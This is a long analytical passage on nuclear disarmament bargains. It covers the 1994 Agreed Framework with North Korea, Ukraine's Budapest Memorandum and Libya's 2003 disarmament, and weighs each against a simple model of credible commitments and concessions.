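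The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and supply the oil. It took until June to find a reactor that both Koreas would accept. South Korea expected to pay most of the bill and insisted on its own design, while North Korea wanted an American one and resisted for eight months. The Agreed Framework had called for best efforts to sign a supply contract within six months, but KEDO and North Korea took nearly fourteen months, signing it in December 1995. North Korea was responsible for part of the delay.

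KEDO broke ground in August 1997. A year later, North Korea launched a long-range rocket over Japan. The Arms Control Association reported that South Korea and Japan, the main contributors, froze their funding in protest. South Korea was to cover 70% of the reactor project's cost and Japan $1 billion, but several hundred million dollars remained unfunded. Workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, too late to meet the 2003 target date.

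Oil deliveries were also a problem, though a smaller one. KEDO had delivered more than a million tons by January 1999, but it had been short of money for oil since 1995, and Wit warned that the growing shortfall threatened its survival. Wit, Daniel Poneman and Gallucci, who worked on the agreement as American officials, write in *Going Critical* that a lack of funds sometimes slowed the oil "to an ooze".

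Under the agreement, both sides were to start reducing trade barriers by January 1995, but the United States kept most of its economic sanctions for years. It announced a partial lifting in September 1999, after North Korea had promised to suspend long-range missile tests, and a further relaxation in June 2000. The two countries never opened liaison offices in each other's capitals. Quinones says talks about the offices never recovered after North Korean forces shot down an American army helicopter that had strayed across the border in December 1994. Pollack places more of the responsibility on North Korea, which repeatedly blocked a regular American presence in Pyongyang, perhaps hoping to make Washington move faster on the rest of the deal.

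North Korea's record on plutonium was much better. It froze the listed facilities promptly, put the spent fuel under seal and let inspectors stay at Yongbyon. In 1998 American intelligence suspected a secret underground reactor at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors who visited in May 1999 found a grid of tunnels unsuitable for a reactor. As late as 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged that North Korea was upholding its commitments under the agreement.

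President George W. Bush later argued that the United States had kept its commitments and North Korea had not, but History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* disputes this. The timeline only partly supports Bush's claim. The United States never refused outright to build the reactors, and 2003 was a target date for completing them rather than a guarantee. But the reactors were years late, and normal relations were hardly closer than in 1994.

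### The enrichment programme

North Korea had meanwhile been looking for another way to make fissile material. Wit has said that American officials knew from 1998 that it was cheating by working on highly enriched uranium. They did not see this as a reason to end the agreement. According to Lewis, the Clinton administration pressed Pakistan, the suspected supplier of centrifuge technology, to cut North Korea off. It also sought further agreements, beginning with one on missiles. Clinton had appointed William Perry, a former defence secretary, to review North Korea policy, and Perry recommended this approach. It nearly produced a missile deal before Clinton left office.

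The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, was more sceptical of the agreement. North Korea warned in February and June that it might abandon the agreement if the reactors were delayed further. In January 2002 Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". Powell still wanted talks and in March told an envoy, Charles Pritchard, to arrange them. When North Korea accepted, the White House told Pritchard not to reply, according to an Arms Control Association review of Pritchard's memoir.

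That summer, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea's enrichment effort was much larger than they had thought. In October Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang with this finding. Their reply is still disputed. The American delegation reported that Kang Sok Ju, the vice minister who had signed the 1994 agreement, admitted to the programme. One Free Korea's *Three Pinocchios* (2015), a blog post by a critic of the agreement, quotes a press account in which Kelly and Pritchard passed each other notes to check their understanding and agreed that the meaning was clear. North Korea's foreign minister later maintained that Kang had said only that the country was entitled to such a programme.

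In November 2002, KEDO's members decided to stop oil shipments starting in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, and on 10 January 2003 it became the first state to announce its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed that it did not have to wait the usual three months, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice with one day left. It restarted the reactor and separated plutonium from the stored fuel rods. KEDO suspended construction of the new reactors in December 2003 and cancelled them in May 2006. North Korea tested a nuclear device that October.

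Whether ending the agreement made sense depends partly on how far enrichment had advanced by 2002. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Kelly said in March 2003 that production might be "months and not years" away. But the Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed* points out that the CIA's next report described the plant only as an apparent goal, and the one after that didn't mention it.

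Harrison, a journalist and longtime visitor to Pyongyang, argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005) that the administration had presented a worst case as fact. The known purchases were small or had failed. In 1999 North Korea tried to buy two frequency converters, which regulate the power supply to centrifuges, but a production plant would need hundreds. In 2003 European and Egyptian authorities stopped a 22-ton shipment of aluminium tubes, the first part of a 200-ton order. Harrison thought North Korea might have a pilot project, a plan to make low-enriched fuel for the promised reactors, or no coherent programme.

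Other evidence suggested a larger enrichment program. A former State Department official, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007), believed North Korea had probably imported components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that 1,300 high-performance machines would need about three years to make the 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a simple bomb. At that rate, 3,000 to 5,000 machines would need nine to sixteen months, or less than half as long for a more efficient bomb design. That would roughly match the CIA's forecast. But the official did not know how many machines North Korea had assembled, and Pollack cites one account that the machines might have had only a third of the capacity Garwin assumed.

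Although Gallucci had good reason to defend the 1994 agreement, he and Mitchell Reiss, a former State Department policy chief, published a reply that rejected almost every point in Harrison's case, according to Talking Points Memo. In 2007, however, the intelligence official Joseph DeTrani told the Senate that the United States was less sure than it had been, according to KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007).

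In November 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker rows of advanced centrifuges that appeared to be fully operational. He had expected a few dozen first-generation machines, and he did not believe his hosts' claim that construction had begun only in April 2009 (Hecker 2010, *What I Found in North Korea*). The visit makes it hard to argue that North Korea had made no serious enrichment effort. It does not prove that a large plant was under construction in 2002, because North Korea could have done most of the work in the eight years after the agreement collapsed.

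The agreement's detailed provisions covered plutonium. It dealt with enrichment only indirectly, by committing North Korea to take steps to implement a declaration with South Korea that banned all enrichment plants. Harrison concedes that any enrichment effort was therefore technically a violation. However, inspectors had no right to look for undeclared sites until a significant portion of the first light-water reactor was complete, so the delay in building the reactors also delayed the inspections most likely to expose cheating.

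### Cheating, hedging or waiting for collapse

One Free Korea argues that Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il always wanted the bomb and treated the agreement as a way to get aid while giving up little. North Korea could not yet fit a warhead to a missile, so freezing its plutonium was a small sacrifice for the time being. Some evidence of early intent supports this. Pollack cites a specialist who dates North Korean interest in enrichment to the late 1980s, well before any promised aid could have been late. North Korea had also misled inspectors about its plutonium before 1994.

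The freeze is difficult to reconcile with the simplest version of this theory. A government interested only in getting weapons would hardly have stopped work on two reactors capable of producing enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. North Korea also separated the plutonium soon after the agreement ended and tested a device in 2006, without waiting for a reliable missile warhead. A subtler version, in which its leaders wanted aid first and weapons later, is consistent with these facts, but such leaders would be hard to distinguish from leaders who had not yet decided whether to build weapons.

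If North Korea was instead insuring itself against American delay, its enrichment effort should have grown as the delays mounted. The known purchases roughly fit this pattern. The CIA dated the effort to build a centrifuge plant to about 2000 and the large-scale buying to 2001, when the reactors were years behind schedule and a less friendly US administration had taken office. Pollack thinks North Korean officials probably felt little need to disclose enrichment while KEDO was so far from meeting its own milestones.

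But North Korea already had some insurance, since everyone knew it could restart the Yongbyon reactor and reprocess the fuel rods. A secret plant added nothing to that threat, because a threat cannot influence a government that doesn't know about it. A hidden plant could, however, survive an attack. The United States had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, and centrifuges are much easier to conceal than a reactor. This would be a reason to hedge even if every oil shipment had arrived on time, so late shipments cannot be the whole explanation.

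Others blame the United States for signing a deal it did not expect to have to complete. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, American negotiators hoped that North Korea might "mellow or fall apart" before the reactors were finished. The Soviet Union had recently collapsed, North Korea had lost its subsidies, and a famine in the mid-1990s killed perhaps as many as 2.5 million people. A government that expects its partner to collapse can make generous promises due in ten years and has little reason to hurry to fulfill them.

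There is good evidence of a hope that North Korea would collapse, but less evidence that the Clinton administration delayed the deal because of it. Quinones reports that South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, openly preferred to contain the North until it collapsed, and that Republicans in Congress took the same view. The Republicans did obstruct the agreement, but the officials responsible for carrying it out spent years looking for money, and the next South Korean president, Kim Dae-jung, took on most of the cost of the reactors in 1998. Much of the delay had other causes, such as the argument over reactor design and the reaction to North Korea's rocket launch.

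Hedging explains more of the record than bad faith on one side or deliberate American delay. It explains why North Korea kept the plutonium freeze while developing an alternative, without assuming that its leaders had already decided on a bomb in 1994. Nobody outside Pyongyang has the internal records that would confirm this. In 2006, Quinones expected that the reasons for North Korea's final decision would not be fully known for decades.

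The explanations also overlap. Congress's reluctance to pay gave North Korea a reason to hedge, and once the hedge was discovered, opponents in Washington had grounds to stop paying altogether. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". 38 North's *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025), a review of Wit's recent history of the negotiations, argues that a solution needed a decade or more, while American presidents changed every four or eight years and tended to undo their predecessors' work. The risk that a new president would undo the deal resembles the 10% risk of a broken promise in the worked model, except that it arose at a known date and was probably much higher.

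### What eight years were worth

The freeze kept 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium in the stored fuel rods. If North Korea had extracted it and also run the small reactor for those eight years at 6 kilograms a year, it would have had roughly 70 kilograms more than it did, enough for eleven or twelve bombs at 6 kilograms each. The two larger reactors could have produced far more. Gallucci and Wit, quoted in One Free Korea's *On Iran & N Korea*, recall intelligence estimates from the early 1990s of thirty weapons a year by the end of the decade. That figure assumed that North Korea, which was entering a famine, would finish both reactors. It did not resume work on either after 2002, so the higher estimates may overstate what the agreement prevented. Even eleven or twelve bombs would have been a large addition to the one or two that North Korea might have had in 1994.

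However, North Korea received aid while working on a second route to the bomb, and it never had to explain its past plutonium production. The freeze also left its plants intact, and after the inspectors left, the fuel rods were still at Yongbyon, ready for reprocessing. This is the drawback of letting a weaker state keep the ability to rebuild quickly, although North Korea would probably not have signed otherwise.

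The United States thought North Korea's suspected uranium programme was still years from producing a weapon. By stopping the oil to punish that programme, it released North Korea from restraints on plutonium that the North could use at once. A year's oil cost little compared with the harm a nuclear-armed rival could do. Officials who expected North Korea to get the bomb anyway would have seen less to lose by stopping the oil, and some thought that rewarding a violator would invite further cheating. But according to Stanford University Press's summary of *Hinge Points*, Hecker concludes that ending the agreement allowed North Korea to take decisive steps towards the bomb by reviving its plutonium complex.

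The Bush administration could have kept paying for the plutonium freeze while it negotiated over enrichment. Lewis points out that the administration's own policy review had reached a position close to Perry's before the new intelligence arrived and before anyone could present the offer to North Korea. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), an article on the abandoned construction site, adds that a nearly finished reactor would have given American negotiators something to withhold. Kim Jong Il could have seen the reactor from the coastal railway, and he would have had to choose between electricity and a weapons programme that had not yet tested a bomb.

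In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down the Yongbyon reactor and readmit inspectors in return for energy aid and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The deal was much like the one Bush had inherited, but by then North Korea had tested a nuclear device. Robert Gates, defence secretary under Bush and then Obama, described renewed bargaining with Pyongyang as "buying the same horse twice".

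## Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994

Bill Clinton signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994, about six weeks after the United States concluded the Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea never finished its side of that agreement. Ukraine gave up every nuclear warhead on its territory on schedule and received most of its compensation while the warheads were still leaving. Russia broke the promises that were meant to last beyond the warheads' removal, first in 2014 and on a much larger scale in 2022.

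### An inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic (long-range) and 2,500 tactical (shorter-range) warheads on its territory. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011) counts 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 heavy bombers, all able to strike the United States. Pifer, who helped negotiate their removal as an American diplomat, regards the deal as a success.

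Ukraine could not fire the missiles on its own. According to both governments, a launch needed orders from both Russian rocket-force headquarters and the Ukrainian president. But American officials had assumed that Russians stood guard inside the bunkers where spare warheads were stored, and in autumn 1993 they discovered that only Ukrainian troops were guarding them. The Russian military trusted its former colleagues, though not completely, since it had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

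Budjeryn and Bunn (2020) conclude in *Budapest Memorandum at 25* that Moscow kept operational control of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but that Ukraine had the scientists and industry to supply the missing parts fairly quickly. Budjeryn has elsewhere estimated that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full control.

The state in the worked model pays for its weapon at the outset, whereas Ukraine could have had a usable arsenal quickly and faced the largest bills later. The warheads lasted at most 10 to 15 years, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine would then have needed replacements, which it had no plants to make. Its nuclear option was therefore losing value every year, with or without a deal, so it had less reason to hold out for a better offer. Ukraine also had to hand its weapons to Russia, the country it most feared.

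Shortly after independence, Ukrainian rocket army officers spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials discussing what an independent nuclear force would involve. Ukraine had no test site, no data from Soviet tests and no supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's power but decays. The force would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government did not publicise the review, and Pifer suggests this may have been because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position. In the model, a state that would not build weapons even without concessions gets none. Washington and Moscow could not be sure that Ukraine was such a state, and members of its parliament kept talking about retaining the newest missiles.

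### Lisbon, Massandra and Moscow

Ukraine gave up its tactical nuclear weapons first. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the shipments in March 1992, complaining that Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons, but he let the shipments resume within about a month. The last weapons had left by early May, and Ukraine then spent much of the next two years seeking compensation for them.

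Ukraine wanted to know what would protect it after it gave up the strategic weapons, who would pay for the uranium in the warheads and for destroying the missiles and silos, and how the work would proceed. In the Lisbon Protocol, which five governments signed on 23 May 1992, Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons before these questions were settled. The protocol made Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia parties to START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. It also committed the first three to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter, Kravchuk promised to eliminate all the weapons within seven years.

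In September 1993 Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, met at Massandra, in Crimea, and announced the Massandra Accords. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START I and the protocol, and Russia would return the uranium as reactor fuel. Ukraine would also sell Russia its share of the Black Sea Fleet, and Russia would cancel $2.5 billion of Ukraine's energy debt in exchange. The accords collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv thought Kravchuk had given up too much for too little, and one of his advisers reportedly struck the word "all" from the text on warhead transfers. In November the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, ratified START I on the understanding that Ukraine would have to eliminate only 42% of its warheads, which would have left it with about 1,100.

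The United States left most of the bargaining to Russia and Ukraine until Massandra, then took the lead. On 12 January 1994 Clinton stopped in Kyiv, found Kravchuk having second thoughts about the deal, and warned him that backing out risked major damage to relations with the United States. The next evening he dissuaded Yeltsin from reopening the terms. The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January.

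Kravchuk lost the presidency to Leonid Kuchma that July, but Kuchma completed the deal. In November, the Rada voted 301 to 8 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in a resolution that also declared Ukraine the owner of nuclear weapons. Russia objected, and diplomats agreed on a clarifying note only hours before the ceremony in Budapest.

### Fuel for warheads

The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) provided for "simultaneous actions". Within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads, roughly a tenth of its strategic arsenal. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million in dismantling aid. It also advanced Russia $60 million, because the Russian nuclear ministry could not afford to start making the fuel. At a White House (1994)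 briefing, an official called this a "three-corner deal" in which Ukraine would receive compensation as it transferred the warheads.

Kravchuk and Yeltsin each made a commitment in private letters that was left out of the published text. Kravchuk promised to finish by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend in the Rada. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads, a promise he did not want other former Soviet republics to hear about. Russia later agreed to cancel $400 million to $520 million of energy debt.

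The arrangement resembled the staged exchange in the worked model. Governments can trade warheads and fuel rods in small, matched batches, which they could not do with the reactors promised to North Korea. The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994. Ukraine complained that the fuel was slow to arrive, but deliveries had begun by April. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt cancellation threatened to stop the final shipments, but the two governments resolved it, and the last trains left on 31 May.

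American aid continued for longer. It helped Ukraine destroy missiles, silos and bombers, and provided housing for officers who had lost their posts. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001.

| What Ukraine was promised | When it was due | What Ukraine could withhold in response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel for the strategic warheads | As the warheads left, 1994–96 | The next shipment of warheads |
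| Debt cancellation for the tactical warheads | During the same transfer | The remaining strategic warheads |
| Dismantling aid | As the work proceeded, until 2001 and beyond | Further work on silos and bombers |
| Respect for its borders, and no force or economic coercion | For ever | No warheads after 1 June 1996 |
| Consultation, and in some cases an appeal to the Security Council | Whenever a breach occurred | No warheads after 1 June 1996 |

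### Assurances and guarantees

Ukraine had wanted a treaty on security guarantees, which its deputy foreign minister proposed in July 1993. American officials strongly resisted. A treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, which neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to seek. The Americans also avoided the word "guarantee", which implied the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies, and preferred "assurance", meaning a weaker, political promise. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both. Before the signing in Moscow, American officials therefore stated for the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance" wherever it appeared, and the other two delegations confirmed this.

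In 1992, James Baker, secretary of state under Bush, had accepted the idea of assurances only if they repeated existing commitments. The *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) meets that condition. In each of its first five paragraphs, Russia, Britain and the United States "reaffirm" a commitment they had already made elsewhere. They promise to respect Ukraine's "independence and sovereignty and the existing borders", to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it joins a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies.

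Only two paragraphs of the memorandum deal with what happens after a breach. In the fourth, the three powers promise to "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action" if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". It is somewhat unclear whether the nuclear condition applies to both or only to threats. Even if it applies only to threats, the powers need only ask the Council to act, and Russia has a veto there. In the sixth paragraph, all four signatories agree that they "will consult" if a question arises about the commitments. Kyiv considered this clause very important, but it sets no deadline and no penalty for staying away. The memorandum does not oblige any signatory to send troops, supply weapons or impose sanctions.

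A binding treaty would have changed America's promise more than Russia's, because the UN Charter already bound Russia not to invade its neighbour. Ukraine lacked an outside power with a duty to help if Russia invaded anyway. The Ukrainian government treated the memorandum as a treaty and registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, after losing Crimea. The United States had taken a different view of such documents. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions violated its own, parallel memorandum, the United States replied that the document was "not legally binding".

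### After the last warhead

The order of the steps favoured Russia. Yuriy Dubinin, Russia's chief negotiator, recalls in the journal Russia in Global Affairs that Yeltsin offered security guarantees in January 1993 that would take effect only after Ukraine joined START I and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Trilateral Statement kept that condition. It also required Ukraine to remove the warheads from all 46 of its most modern missiles, the SS-24s, by mid-November 1994, three weeks before the signing in Budapest.

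Ukraine probably still had most of its warheads when it signed the memorandum, and it could have stopped shipping them to Russia if Russia had threatened its borders in the next eighteen months. After the last warheads left in June 1996, it had no comparable response. Russia had to deliver reactor fuel for only about two years, but every future Russian government would have to keep the promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

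The agreement survived for almost eighteen years after the last train carried warheads out of Ukraine. In 2009 Russia and the United States confirmed that the assurances would outlast START I, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine once held 1900 nuclear warheads*. Disarmament therefore did not lead straight to a breach, as it would in the simplest version of the model, but it left Ukraine dependent on Russia continuing to see no advantage in breaking the agreement.

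In February 2014 mass protests drove out Ukraine's Russian-backed president, Viktor Yanukovych. Russian troops seized Crimea, which Russia annexed in March. The United States and Britain took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed a resolution. Together with Ukraine, they also called the consultations that the memorandum provides for, but Russia refused to take part. Budjeryn and Bunn judge that the United States and Britain had thereby fulfilled the letter of the memorandum. Russia then intervened in eastern Ukraine, in a war that had killed about 13,000 people by early 2020.

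Russian leaders offered two defences. Vladimir Putin argued in March 2014 that the revolution had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. That argument would release a government from any agreement whose other party had undergone a revolution. In 2016 the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, claimed that the memorandum's only obligation was not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but the memorandum's first paragraph contradicts this.

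On 19 February 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the signatories, and would now try again. If that failed, he said, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole package of 1994. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, but ruled out joining the fighting. These measures went far beyond what the memorandum required, but because the two countries had not committed to them beforehand, Russia could discount them when deciding whether to invade.

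### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons were Ukraine's only reliable deterrent, because it could not hold off Russia with conventional forces and no state would give it a meaningful security guarantee. Some officials in the first Bush administration had also seen value in a Ukrainian nuclear force as a hedge against a resurgent Russia, but none challenged Secretary of State James Baker, who wanted only one nuclear power in the region. After Russia annexed Crimea, the Ukrainian member of parliament Pavlo Rizanenko told *USA Today*, "If you have nuclear weapons, people don't invade you."

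Pifer rejects this argument in an interview with Averre (2026), published in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*. He said most of the infrastructure for maintaining the weapons was in Russia and would have cost a huge amount to replace. He also doubted that NATO or the European Union would have engaged warmly with a nuclear-armed Ukraine. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) describes the exchange as very much in Ukraine's interest, because it traded deteriorating warheads for reactor fuel, debt relief and international standing. Ash Carter, who worked on the disarmament at the Pentagon and later became defence secretary, said in 2019 that he was unhappy with how the memorandum had turned out but that the Ukrainians had "made the right choice".

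Pifer and Carter were defending their own work, but the technical case is strong. Ukraine would have had to pay for a new weapons industry while its economy was collapsing and Western governments were withholding aid. It would also have needed a year or more to gain full control of the arsenal, which would have given Russia a reason to attack before Ukraine could retaliate.

The claim that the weapons would have been useless is weaker. Pifer wrote in 2011 that they would have brought "little or no real benefits", partly because few people saw a risk of a major war with Russia. If Ukraine had somehow kept even a small working arsenal until 2022, Russia might well not have marched on Kyiv. It is less clear that the arsenal would have protected Crimea, because Ukraine would have had to threaten nuclear war over a peninsula that Russia took almost without fighting.

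A slower handover would not have solved the commitment problem. Rada deputy Dmytro Pavlychko proposed eliminating the older missiles over seven years and the SS-24s over the next seven, and only then joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That schedule would have ended in about 2007, seven years before Russia took Crimea, and many of the warheads would have expired long before then. Ukraine's better hope was to trade the warheads for a firmer Western commitment while they still had value, though Pifer doubts that the U.S. Senate would have approved one.

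### The guarantee Ukraine wants now

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, has called the memorandum a failed document. But Clinton wrote on the 2026 anniversary of the signing that Ukraine had met its obligations and had every right to expect the other signatories to honour theirs, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

In the peace talks that began in 2025, Kyiv has sought an American guarantee on the NATO model, approved by Congress, which would be stronger than the promises of 1994. Washington said in November 2026 that it would consider one, according to Zoria's *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (2026). Seeking approval from Congress would reverse the American decision of the 1990s to keep the assurances away from the Senate. A vote would make the commitment harder for a later president to disown and would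 show whether it had support outside the White House.

A guarantee of this kind would provide a continuing benefit, as America's alliance with South Korea does, and Ukraine could watch, before any attack came, for signs that the guarantee was weakening. But Ukraine no longer has warheads to hold back until the guarantee takes effect. Its main leverage is that it can withhold agreement to a settlement. It will lose much of that leverage once it signs, so it has good reason to want the guarantee in force before then.

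The American envoy, President Trump's son-in-law, has also said that any guarantee must be unlikely ever to be used. He may mean that the United States wants a settlement stable enough that another invasion is unlikely. He could also mean that the United States will make a commitment only if it expects no attack, and such a commitment would be of little use to Ukraine. As of late November 2026, the Ukrainian government said it had not yet seen any commitment in writing.

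## Libya's disarmament and the war of 2011

Unlike Ukraine, which gave up existing warheads, Libya gave up a programme that was still years from producing one. On 19 December 2003 its government announced that it would abandon the programme, and within nine months the equipment it had bought on the black market was gone. In March 2011 American, British and French forces began bombing the army of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and that October Libyan rebels killed him. North Korean officials have cited his fate ever since as a reason to keep their own weapons.

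### A programme years from a bomb

Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and began looking for a nuclear weapon the next year. Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, describes how Gaddafi's representatives tried to buy one from China, Pakistan and India, all of which refused. Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 because the Soviet Union insisted on it before supplying a research reactor, but Libya kept seeking a bomb in secret. It had plenty of money but few trained scientists. Components for a uranium-conversion plant arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and Libyan engineers did not finish putting it together until 1998.

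In the 1990s Libya turned to the smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid him $100 million to $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges, due by June 2003. The package included blueprints for a Chinese warhead. But in 2002 Libya had only one working group of nine centrifuges, and the two tests it ran that year used no uranium.

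Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had a "gut feeling" that Libya was three to seven years from a weapon. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whom Pauly quotes, thinks the project is "better described as a plan than a program". Pauly counters that in 2003 Libya's leaders were still spending heavily on it and believed they were only a few years from success.

The worked model assumed that a state that tries to build a weapon always succeeds. Suppose instead that the attempt succeeds with probability p, and that failure leaves the state with 0.2 per period forever. With a rebuild time of five periods, building is worth 1 + 2.362p and doing nothing is worth 2, so the state would build only if p were above 42%. If a period is a year, the threshold rises across ElBaradei's range from 34% at three years to 52% at seven.

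If both sides thought that Libya had an even chance of success in five years, the highest credible concession would be 0.318 per period, compared with 0.436 for a state certain to succeed. A state with a weak programme therefore gets a smaller concession. It also has little leverage if the concessions stop, because its threat to build would no longer be credible if its engineers seemed slightly less capable.

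### Equipment first, rewards later

In the announcement that covered its nuclear programme, Libya also promised to destroy its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. The nuclear part moved fastest.

| Date | What Libya gave up | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Secrecy about its weapons programmes | Public statements of welcome from President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair |
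| January 2004 | About 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents, flown to Tennessee | |
| March 2004 | More than 1,000 further centrifuge and missile parts | |
| By September 2004 | The last of the material from Khan's network | |
| 2004 or 2005 | | An end to most American sanctions |
| May and June 2006 | | Full diplomatic relations with the United States, removal from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and a British non-aggression pledge |
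| October 2007 | | Election to a temporary seat on the Security Council |

The sources disagree about when the United States lifted its sanctions. Davenport and Atlas (2018), in *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*, say it did so in 2004, after the dismantling, whereas Pauly dates the main step to April 2005. Libya had wanted protection before it disarmed, and early in the 2003 talks its negotiators asked for non-aggression pacts. The Americans and British replied that the weapons had to go first. The United States never put a security promise in writing, and Britain did so only in June 2006, almost two years after the last of Khan's equipment had left Libya.

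Gaddafi came to think he had received too little for disarming. In 2009 he held up a shipment of enriched uranium that Libya had promised to send abroad, and his son Saif blamed this partly on the slow improvement in relations with Washington. The next year Gaddafi told an American audience by video link that Libya "has not been compensated for its good deed" (Hwang 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*). When promised concessions are late, the weaker state's usual remedy is to hold back its next delivery, but by then Libya had almost nothing left to deliver.

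### Whether the war broke the deal

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces set out to crush it. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all measures necessary" to protect civilians, by ten votes to none with five abstentions (Kellerhals 2011, *U.N. Security Council Approves No-Fly Zone over Libya*). American strikes began two days later. AFRICOM, the American military command for Africa, called them limited in nature, duration and scope (*Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya*).

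State Department spokesman Mark Toner said that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its decision to disarm in 2003, and that Gaddafi had brought on the war by attacking his own people. Toner was right about the motive for the intervention. No government bombed Libya because it had given up its centrifuges, and the United States had signed no agreement that protected Gaddafi regardless of what he did at home.

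Britain's position is more awkward because in its 2006 letter it promised not to use force against Libya's "territorial integrity or political independence" and to settle differences peacefully. That phrase comes from the UN Charter, which also lets the Security Council authorise force, so British lawyers could argue that the promise allowed for force authorised by the Council. But the Council had authorised the protection of civilians, and the air campaign continued until the government fell. Pauly concludes that both countries reneged, Britain on a written commitment and the United States on an assurance it had given in the talks. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, say only that the United States "arguably" did.

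Gaddafi's concern was broader than the legal question. Throughout the talks he had worried that the United States wanted to overthrow him, and American negotiators had told the Libyans that it did not. A ruler who has disarmed needs that to remain true, because an attack is just as dangerous to him whether the reason is his old weapons programme or something else.

The decision does not look like a calculated betrayal. Pauly compared the memoirs of six people who took part in the American deliberations, including President Barack Obama, and found that none of the senior officials appears to have mentioned the 2003 bargain. When Obama asked the junior staff for their views, a few worried that countries such as Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion then moved on. William Burns, who had negotiated with the Libyans, later credited Gaddafi with keeping his side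 of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons. In the worked model, a stronger state stops providing concessions because it calculates that the weaker one can no longer respond, but in 2011 Washington could abandon the bargain without anyone making that calculation.

### Whether a bomb would have saved Gaddafi

If Libya had continued its nuclear program in 2003 and ElBaradei's guess was right, it would have had a weapon by about 2010, before the uprising. The governments that went to war to protect Libyan civilians would probably have been much more cautious about bombing a ruler who could retaliate with a nuclear weapon. Toner said he was glad that Libya had disarmed because Gaddafi might have used such weapons against his people, so he effectively conceded that they would have changed the crisis.

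One reply is that the Libyan people started the war, and missiles cannot deter protests. *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*, from the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits them rather than a foreign government with bringing Gaddafi down. This describes how the war began better than how it ended. The State Department justified the strikes by saying that Gaddafi had threatened to show no mercy to several hundred thousand people in Benghazi. If the danger was that serious, foreign aircraft saved the uprising, and a weapon that kept them away would have helped Gaddafi even though he could not use it on the rebels.

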